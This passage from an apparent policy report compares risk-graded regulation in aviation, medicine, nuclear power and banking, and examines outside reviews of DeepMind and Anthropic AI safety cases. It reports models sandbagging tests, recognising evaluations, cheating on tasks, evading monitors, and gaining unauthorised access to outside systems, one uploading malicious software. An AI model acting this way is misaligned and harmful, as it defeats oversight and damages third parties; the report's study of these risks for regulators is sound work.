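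The table only partly supports this complaint, because a company with a high rating gets class 2 for a critical item that is complex but familiar. EASA replied that the law did not allow it to use performance as the only criterion, and that two or three classes would be too few for such varied items. It also stressed that the class is only an indicator and the final level of involvement could be higher or lower, so specialists still use their judgement, with the table as a guide.

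Under the 2016 proposal, EASA could also let companies with a good record approve certain major changes themselves. EASA estimated that this would save them roughly €0.9 million to €1.8 million a year, or 13% to 26% of the fees for the relevant approvals. It also expected the new method to make aircraft safer, but did not estimate how many unsafe designs the method would catch. The case for the method rests more on the argument that it uses scarce staff well than on measured results.

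### An illustration for frontier AI

An AI regulator could apply the same three steps to the claims in a safety case, but it would first have to decide what the criteria mean for a frontier developer.

A developer's performance rating should reflect how well it finds its own mistakes. A regulator could look at how many serious errors reviewers found in the developer's earlier safety cases, whether they got the same results when they repeated its tests, and whether it reported incidents on time. It could also compare the developer's past forecasts of its models' capabilities with what those models later did. Revenue and general reputation would not count. A good rating in one field should not carry over to another. EASA warns that a company's rating for aircraft electronics may not apply to cybersecurity if it has little experience there. Similarly, an AI developer that tests carefully for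 biological risks may be poor at protecting its models' weights.

Novelty could come from a new training method, a new kind of access (such as letting a model control users' computers) or a new kind of argument. For example, a developer that had always argued its models were incapable of serious harm would be making a novel case if it began to rely on safeguards instead. The aviation rule about lost know-how would also be useful, because a developer that had lost most of its safety team might no longer understand methods it had used for years.

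Many claims would count as complex because they depend on how experts interpret test results. EASA lists the use of AI in an aircraft's security measures as an example of complexity, so an AI system that monitors another AI system would presumably qualify. A claim would be critical if an error in it could contribute to mass deaths or to people losing control of a model.

The following table applies the aviation method to an imaginary developer. The ratings are invented.

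| Claim | Performance in this field | Novel or complex? | Critical? | Likelihood of an unnoticed mistake | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter for abusive messages works as well as it did in the last model | High | Neither | No | Very low | 1 |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the usual tests | High | Complex | Yes | Low | 2 |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, according to a new automated test | High | Both | Yes | Medium | 3 |
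| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | Medium | Complex | Yes | Medium | 3 |
| AI agents that help to build the next model cannot evade monitoring | Unknown | Both | Yes | High | 4 |

The regulator would read only a small part of the usual evidence on biological weapons, which seems too little for a mistake that could kill thousands of people. In aviation, even the worst critical failure usually destroys one aircraft. An AI regulator could add a column for extreme harm, with class 3 for a very low or low likelihood and class 4 for anything higher. The claim based on the usual biological tests would then move up to class 3. The claim based on the new test and the claim about stolen weights would move up to class 4.

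A new regulator would have no performance ratings, so every developer would start as "unknown". Even in the original aviation table, every critical claim would then fall in class 3, or in class 4 if it was novel or complex. The method would therefore save little work on severe risks at first, and developers would have to earn any deference over several releases.

Developers could also try to influence the result by how they divide up their evidence. EASA's *How will the Agency notify the acceptance of the certification basis?* explains that an item can be as small as a single document or as large as a whole project. An AI developer might break a difficult argument into pieces that each look routine. The step that joins them, from test results to a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of catastrophe, might then not appear in any item. The CAA requires that an aircraft maker's items together cover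 every applicable requirement. An AI regulator would similarly need to require that the items cover every step of the argument, and should treat the overall conclusion as a separate critical item.

An error in judging severity would also affect the final class. In aircraft certification, the regulator can correct some errors later, because applicants must report difficulties that might change its level of involvement, and it must update that level when new information appreciably changes the risk.

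### Medical devices and nuclear plants

American regulation of medical devices relies much more on severity. FDA's *515 Program Initiative* describes three classes, based on a device's risk and the controls it needs:

- Class I devices, such as oxygen masks, pose the least risk. Most can go on sale without a submission to the FDA. They make up about 47% of devices, according to ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics*, a guide from a professional society for health economics.
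- Class II devices usually need the FDA's clearance, for which the maker typically shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- Class III devices need full approval, and the maker must submit evidence that the device is safe and effective.

A device's class depends on its type and intended use, as FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains, so a company with an excellent record follows the same review route as a newcomer. Novelty has some influence, because class III devices tend to be the first of their kind as well as risky. The system is more predictable than the aviation method, but it cannot distinguish a routine claim about a device from a doubtful one, at least when assigning the route.

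Putting a device in a high class also does little if the regulator doesn't carry out the review that class requires. Congress created the current system in 1976, and some types of device already on the market went into class III. The FDA let companies sell new versions of these devices through the lighter clearance route until it either moved them to a lower class or required full approval. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* notes that the agency didn't start a programme to settle the remaining cases until 2009.

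Nuclear regulators use a "graded approach", in which the strictness of control depends on how likely a loss of control is and how bad the consequences would be. *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2021) recommends that the regulator identify the decision it has to make, rank the factors that bear on it, and combine them using expert judgement. The agency does not prescribe a table like the aviation one, because countries rank the factors differently.

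A nuclear regulator's level of scrutiny depends mainly on the size of the possible radiation risk, which is affected by factors such as a reactor's power, the radioactive material it contains and how many people live nearby. The regulator may exempt the least dangerous activities from some controls, and may examine the most dangerous in detail before authorising them. Within a review, it gives more attention to novel designs, unfamiliar methods of analysis and results close to a safety limit.

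Track record has a smaller role. The IAEA discusses it mainly when covering inspections of plants that are already licensed. An operator whose performance is declining should get more inspections, while inspectors might check smaller samples at one with a sustained good record.

| | Aircraft in Europe and Britain | Medical devices in the United States | Nuclear installations under IAEA guidance |
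|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator grades | Each item of evidence | Each type of device | The installation, and issues within it |
| Role of severity | One of four criteria | Main criterion | Main criterion |
| Role of novelty | Raises the class | First-of-a-kind devices tend to be in the highest class | Increases the attention an issue gets |
| Role of track record | Can change the class by up to two | None in the choice of class | Mainly adjusts later inspections |
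| How the regulator decides | Fixed tables, adjusted by judgement | Published classes | Expert judgement |

The nuclear approach suits catastrophic risks better, because a good record does not excuse a dangerous plant from close review. But its results depend heavily on who applies it. The IAEA reports that regulators in different countries understand the graded approach differently, and that most of its peer reviews have led to recommendations or suggestions about that approach. Officials under pressure to approve a project could rank the factors to suit the answer they wanted, which would be harder to hide with a fixed table.

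### Track records and rare catastrophes

Critics of using track record can point out that a developer might handle ordinary failures well for years and still be unprepared for a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator does not know whether a developer is careful or careless, and thinks each equally likely. A careful developer makes a serious error in its test reports in 10% of releases, and a careless one in 50%. After five releases without such an error, the chance that the developer is careless falls from 50% to about 5%:

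0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose that a careful developer has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each release, and a careless one a one-in-100 chance. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the developer is careless has fallen only from 50% to about 45%:

0.99²⁰ / (0.99²⁰ + 0.9999²⁰) ≈ 0.45.

The regulator has learned a lot about the developer's test reports but almost nothing about the risk that the developer will cause a catastrophe, even though a careless developer is 100 times as dangerous as a careful one.

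Defenders of the aviation method can reply that it rates companies on how well they find and correct their own failures to comply, which happen often enough to measure, rather than on their accidents. If the same carelessness causes both reporting errors and catastrophes, a good reporting record is some evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. This assumption is reasonable when a catastrophe would come from skipped tests or poor maintenance, but less convincing when the danger is something the developer's methods cannot detect, such as a model that behaves well only during tests. A conscientious developer could then report accurately on every release and still miss the danger.

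A track record can also go out of date. A developer may have earned its rating when delays did it little harm, and then face a release on which the company's future depends. Regulators can take back powers they have delegated, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with some of Boeing's before returning them, but they first have to notice the change.

For this reason, aircraft authorities do not rely on the class alone. Under both the CAA and the European rules, the authority can review any of the applicant's compliance data, whatever the item's class. EASA's *Level of involvement* (2012) quotes an earlier version of the rule that also let the agency make any inspection and carry out or witness any test needed to check the applicant's declaration. When the authority audits approved companies, it also samples project files, including those on items it did not verify during certification.

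These powers give companies a reason to take care even with class 1 items. In the aviation tables, if a company's rating drops from high to medium, every critical item it submits afterwards moves up one class. One bad audit could therefore slow its approvals for years. An AI developer that releases several models a year would feel this penalty quickly.

The threat of an audit does less to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that does not know about a flaw has no reason to change its behaviour. The regulator then has to find the flaw itself, but the staff shortage that led it to defer also limits how often it can check. If it checks 5% of its class 1 items at random, it will miss at least 95% of the flaws in them on average. Aircraft authorities can partly compensate by correcting a design after problems appear in service, but an AI regulator could not recall published weights.

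A regulator could keep most of the savings by limiting how far a good track record can reduce review. It might let developers earn class 1 or 2 for claims about reversible harm, but require at least class 3 for any claim whose failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. In the earlier example with 100 claims, the regulator would always check the ten most dangerous thoroughly and use track record to decide how closely to check the other 90.

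## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases

How much of a safety case a regulator can leave unchecked depends on how often developers get such arguments wrong. There is little evidence on this for frontier AI, because outsiders have published close reviews of only a few cases. The most detailed reviews cover one argument by Google DeepMind and three by Anthropic. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but they serve the same purpose as safety cases, since each argues from evidence that the risk from certain models is very low.

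### Google DeepMind's argument

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without human overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In outline, the argument is:

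1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the claim about stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled staff from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that it lacked these abilities, and the model did poorly on them.

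*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports how six outside reviewers assessed the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They relied on public documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. Under this method, a case is good enough only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The developer must explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Reviewers record every specific reason for doubt as a defeater, and the developer has to answer it, narrow the claim, or assess the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

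### Defeaters in the DeepMind case

Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers looked for cases where they had. Their examples included CrowdStrike's faulty update and the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty code in 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the normal checks without anyone having to hide it.

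CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight, whose loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers took as the threshold for severe harm. The two cases show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, but because both were accidents, they do not show how often a model trying to do harm would get such an opportunity.

Other defeaters weaken the reason for believing a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, its low scores would show only the least it could do. DeepMind mentioned this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out.

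The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail. DeepMind had already acknowledged half of them in its own paper but had not resolved them. It said it expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Several of the defeaters change what DeepMind would have to prove. If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, DeepMind only has to show that it lacks one of them. But a user or another program might tell the model where it is running, so a stealthy model could do harm without situational awareness of its own. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

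The reviewers also described harms that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, a safety researcher might test an AI agent in an environment that has powerful credentials and, by mistake, an open internet connection. Testing the model for those capabilities could not rule out this kind of harm.

### Counter-cases

A counter-case arranges defeaters into an argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, but it does not have to show that the system is dangerous. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, about DeepMind's tests, its reliance on human oversight and its narrow focus on the finished model.

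The reviewers thought that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three different tests, because in nine of them the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automated filter. Two more stealth tests were weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models steered people towards a bad decision without being detected in 35% to 56% of attempts.

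To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no figures, because the estimates would have been highly subjective, but invented ones show why the question matters. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a certain test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time, because the test is narrow or the model is holding back. A failure is then

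0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

times as likely if the model lacks the ability. A reviewer who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be 66% confident that the model lacks it. Failures on nine independent tests of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.9⁹, or about 320, and raise the reviewer's confidence above 99%. Nine versions of the same test might leave it close to 66%, because whatever made the model fail one would probably make it fail the others.

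One objection is that DeepMind's paper never describes the oversight its argument depends on, including who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene and who could shut the model down. An AI can also produce more work than people can realistically review, and staff may check it less as they come to trust it. If models help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer independent.

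The last counter-case resembles Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start from a finished model. DeepMind's case contains no evidence about how the company controls changes to a model after testing, protects its test software from tampering or gives its safety staff the authority to stop a release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks for attaching test results to a claim with no argument in between. The reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case, so it may be common in the field.

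### Which system the case covered

DeepMind did not make clear whether its safety claim covered the model alone or also the software, tools and people around it, so the reviewers drew up their own description of a typical system. That system had 11 components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind tested only the model.

The other components can make up for abilities the model lacks. With memory that lasts between sessions, the model could gradually learn where it is running, and software that links many small actions could produce a harmful result from steps that each look harmless. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the tested abilities, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

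The reviewers also could not tell who would use the system. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean only Google DeepMind or all of Google, a company with products such as Search and Android and about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so a regulator that accepted the case would not have known which users or harms it covered.

But DeepMind may never have meant the case to justify a release. The model card, a public summary released with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the case, but a later version of the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not establish whether the case had influenced the release decision. They judged it by the standards of a release decision, which may be harsh for a research paper. Some of the missing documents may exist inside Google.

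The reviewers called the case unusually explicit for a public safety argument about a frontier model, and said its faults reflect the state of the field. They said that if they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A regulator could do the same, and would learn within days whether the developer had the documents.

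### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has had much better access to Anthropic. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do let it use their models for its research.

METR's first review of this kind covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which Anthropic defined as autonomous action by a misaligned model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. It also interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial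 inconsistencies.

One of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors can search this text for bad intentions, but a model that was punished in training for writing them down may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A regulator that had accepted the first answer would have relied on a mistake that Anthropic had not noticed.

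An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. METR judged the evidence strong enough overall to support the report's conclusion.

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, did less well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but METR was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

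The reviewers had two major objections. The model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed more. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in 5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

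The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiment on the model's skill at covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

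### The survey of 16 employees

The same survey was central to the third document METR reviewed, a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An AI that could do research without people might, for instance, speed up the development of weapons or of more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and treated a model's ability to do so as an early sign of whether it could automate research in other dangerous fields.

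Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show it was below the danger threshold. Anthropic therefore asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible.

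Anthropic contacted the five participants who had given worrying answers. Four then said the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that the fifth employee had clearly been answering a different question. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

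The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance could all have chosen it. The survey form also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule the danger in or out, and listed abilities that "we don't expect to see". Because Anthropic questioned only those who had given worrying answers, it could find mistakes that overstated the risk but not those that understated it.

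METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation of AI research does not rule out the danger that a model could speed it up enormously, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

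### A true conclusion and an adequate case

A safety case can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons. If 1 in 50 models is dangerous, a developer that declares every model safe will be right 98% of the time, but its safety cases will be useless for finding the dangerous one. A regulator needs to know whether a safety case would have come out differently if the model had been dangerous. Anthropic's survey might have come out the same, since employees who saw a substantial risk could still have given the most reassuring answer.

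| Case | Did the reviewers accept the conclusion? | What did they think of the case's evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming | They did not judge whether the model was dangerous | Weak support for the claim about real use |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Yes | Strong enough overall |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | Yes | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Yes | Inadequate |

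METR filled gaps in the two Opus 4.6 safety cases partly with evidence from after the model's release. In March it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities emerging. In May it relied on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

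A regulator deciding before release could run tests like METR's. METR made a similar assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, 2025). But the regulator could not have known how months of public use would turn out. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would have had good reason to refuse the case or ask for more evidence, even though METR later judged the risk to be very low.

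Public use is also better evidence about some risks than others. Many people try to get a new model to do their work, so if it could automate a whole field of research, somebody would probably notice. A few months without a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because even a dangerous model probably wouldn't cause one that soon.

### Incidents found later

METR wrote both its reviews of Opus 4.6 without knowing about an earlier security incident involving the model. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One of the incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts,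 and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

This shows that a lack of known incidents can mean nobody has looked in the right place. It does not refute METR's conclusions, because the harm was far from catastrophic and the incident happened in a test of an unfinished version. The incident also resembles the accident that DeepMind's reviewers had imagined in April, in which a test environment has an internet connection it should not have. The reviewers had identified a realistic hazard by drawing up their own list, although the accident happened at a different company.

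Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After closer study it concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed this incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

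METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It can examine transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. This access should let METR check Anthropic's account against original records, whereas for the survey it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, The Decoder reports.

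### METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study was not part of the inquiry into the incidents. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly to assist human researchers.

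In the spring, METR had said that Anthropic overlooked this possibility in its argument. The study shows that a developer could correctly rule out full automation and still miss a large change in its own research. It does not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because it includes newer and more capable models. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

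Outsiders cannot easily check the study. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In the March review, by contrast, METR said the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could help others speed up too. Without access to the evidence, a regulator would have to defer to METR instead of Anthropic.

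### What would settle the question

In two of the four reviews, outside reviewers found the evidence clearly too weak for the conclusion. Four reviews of two developers cannot show how often safety cases are inadequate. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of inadequate cases would be about 7% to 93%.

The reviewed safety cases are not a random sample, because both companies chose to publish them. Companies that expect embarrassing results may keep theirs private, in which case the unpublished cases are probably worse. But published cases can also look weaker than they are when the company withholds good evidence, and METR dropped several objections after Anthropic responded privately. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's two 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

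The reviewers' approach also affects the results. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, and people who look for faults will find more of them. This is a good way to test a safety case, but it makes the number of faults they find hard to interpret.

A regulator could get better evidence by requiring developers to submit the safety cases they use for release decisions, then reviewing a random sample thoroughly. Reviewers would record their verdicts before release so that later experience could not influence them. As in Gujarat, a second team could repeat a sample of the reviews. The regulator could also plant errors in practice cases to measure how many the reviewers miss.

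As with track records, the regulator would have to judge these verdicts by errors that are more common than catastrophes. Developers could help by making predictions that could prove wrong, such as the longest task a model will complete without human help. METR asked Anthropic for claims of this kind in March. The regulator could then count how many predictions were wrong, how many test results changed when someone repeated the test, and how many incidents happened in ways the safety case did not cover.

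If reviewers checked 60 randomly chosen claims and found no errors, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such claims were wrong. The claims would have to come from many cases, because a single bad assumption can affect every claim in one document. The regulator would also need to sample the most dangerous claims separately, since a low error rate among routine claims would be weak evidence that the dangerous ones were right.

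## What happened when banks and aircraft makers assessed themselves

A bank that estimates a borrower's chance of default finds out within a year whether the borrower defaulted, so a regulator can check the bank's estimates against the results of thousands of loans. AI developers' claims about catastrophic risk are almost never tested this way, so the best evidence on what companies do when regulators rely on their assessments comes from other industries. The most precise measurements come from German banks, and Boeing's 737 MAX is one of the most thoroughly investigated failures.

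### How banks came to estimate their own risks

When borrowers default, the bank's capital absorbs the first losses. Capital is the money shareholders have put in or left in the business. Regulators require a minimum amount because governments tend to protect depositors and rescue large banks, so a bank does not bear the full cost of its failure. Shareholders usually prefer to put in less, since they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment.

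Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. The required capital was

8% × risk weight × loan amount.

Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies and charge them more interest without holding more capital.

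Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weight with one based on their own estimates. The most important estimate is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. The bank calculates the risk weight by putting this estimate into a formula that regulators wrote. At a default chance of 0.38%, for example, the weight is 65% and the bank needs €5.19 of capital per €100 lent. At 0.54%, the weight is 76% and the bank needs €6.09.

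A bank could apply to use a statistical model for these estimates only after using it internally for at least three years. Regulators examined each model and held back those they found unsatisfactory. After approval, the bank had to compare the model's predictions with actual defaults every year and adjust the model if the two differed. Regulators therefore reviewed the method closely and then deferred to the numbers it produced. A regulator that approved an AI developer's testing method, and then let the developer apply it to each new model, would be doing much the same.

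### The German comparison

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) checked the banks' numbers against German central bank records for 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample used their own estimates, but these were mostly large and accounted for about half of the loans.

Where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, the 45 banks predicted on average that 1.76% of borrowers would default within a year, and 2.59% did. The predictions were too low in all five years, including the recovery, so the financial crisis in 2008 and 2009 can't be the only explanation.

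The same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rules and others not yet under them. The banks estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimates for the second group did not affect required capital. For that group, the banks predicted a default rate of 2.62%, and the actual rate was 2.17%.

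The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once, where one bank's loan was already under the new rules and the other's was not yet. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. The bank whose required capital depended on the estimate put the chance of default 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did.

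The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, about 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%. Lenders normally charge more when they expect more defaults, so this suggests the banks knew more about the risk than their official estimates showed. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

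The formula rewards optimism most when a borrower already looks safe, because a small cut in a low estimate reduces required capital a great deal. The errors followed the same pattern:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
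| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks had no reason to be optimistic, because sorting loans by estimate puts the borrowers that banks happened to underestimate into the lowest group. But the comparison of two banks lending to the same company shows a similar pattern, with a gap between their estimates of about 30% for the safer half of companies and 12% for the riskier half. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-funded banks lending to the same company.

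If the formula had used actual default rates instead of the banks' own estimates, the banks would have needed a total of €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

### Bias without fraud

Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The study found no sign that banks cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules.

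A bank needed permission to change an approved model, but some of the model's inputs were matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's managers. Under an approved model, bad news about a borrower raised the bank's required capital, so staff had less reason to look for it or write it down. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but they still underestimated the overall level of risk.

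The bias was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs themselves. It was weaker for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, possibly because a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with the rating. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so this second result is only suggestive.

Lower capital requirements let the 45 banks grow. Around the time of the reform, their lending rose by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed weights. Smaller banks, which could not afford the modelling, lost market share. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk. Some of it may have gone to good borrowers that the old rules had penalised.

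### The floor under banks' models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these standards, agreed to limit how much capital a bank could save by using its own models. If *M* is the requirement according to the bank's models and *S* is the requirement under the standard weights, the bank must hold the larger of

*M* and 0.725 × *S*.

This is partial deference. The regulator accepts the bank's estimates until they reduce its total requirement by 27.5%, and ignores any further reduction. The floor limits the damage when the estimates are wrong, though it does not make them more accurate. The floor also reduces the motive for optimism, because a bank already at the floor gains nothing from a lower estimate.

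The European Union began applying the floor in January 2025 at 50% of the standard requirement. The floor is 55% in 2026 and will rise each year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030. Britain is due to begin in January 2027.

The German figures give a rough idea of how much protection this provides. The unsecured part of the loans came to about €1,003 billion, so a weight of 100% would require €80.2 billion of capital, almost exactly what the actual default rates implied. The banks' own estimates required €45.6 billion. A 72.5% floor would raise that to €58.2 billion, which closes just over a third of the gap. The 2026 floor would be €44.1 billion and would make no difference. (In practice the floor applies to everything a bank holds, so the effect on a real bank would depend on its other assets.)

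Until the end of 2032, European law also lets a bank calculating its floor give a company without an outside credit rating a weight of 65% if the bank itself puts the company's yearly chance of default at 0.5% or less. These are the borrowers whose risk German banks understated most. Applying this concession to the two safest groups in the table would lower even the full 72.5% floor to about €43.5 billion, so the floor would have no effect on these loans.

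The floor brings back part of the problem with Basel I. A bank whose capital requirement is set by the floor can't reduce it by lending to a safer borrower, so it may as well choose a riskier one that pays more.

### How Boeing approves aircraft for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Under a programme that started in 2009, it authorises a unit inside a company to make findings on its behalf. Boeing employs and pays the members of its unit. The FAA (2026) calls the unit an independent group within the company that represents the agency.

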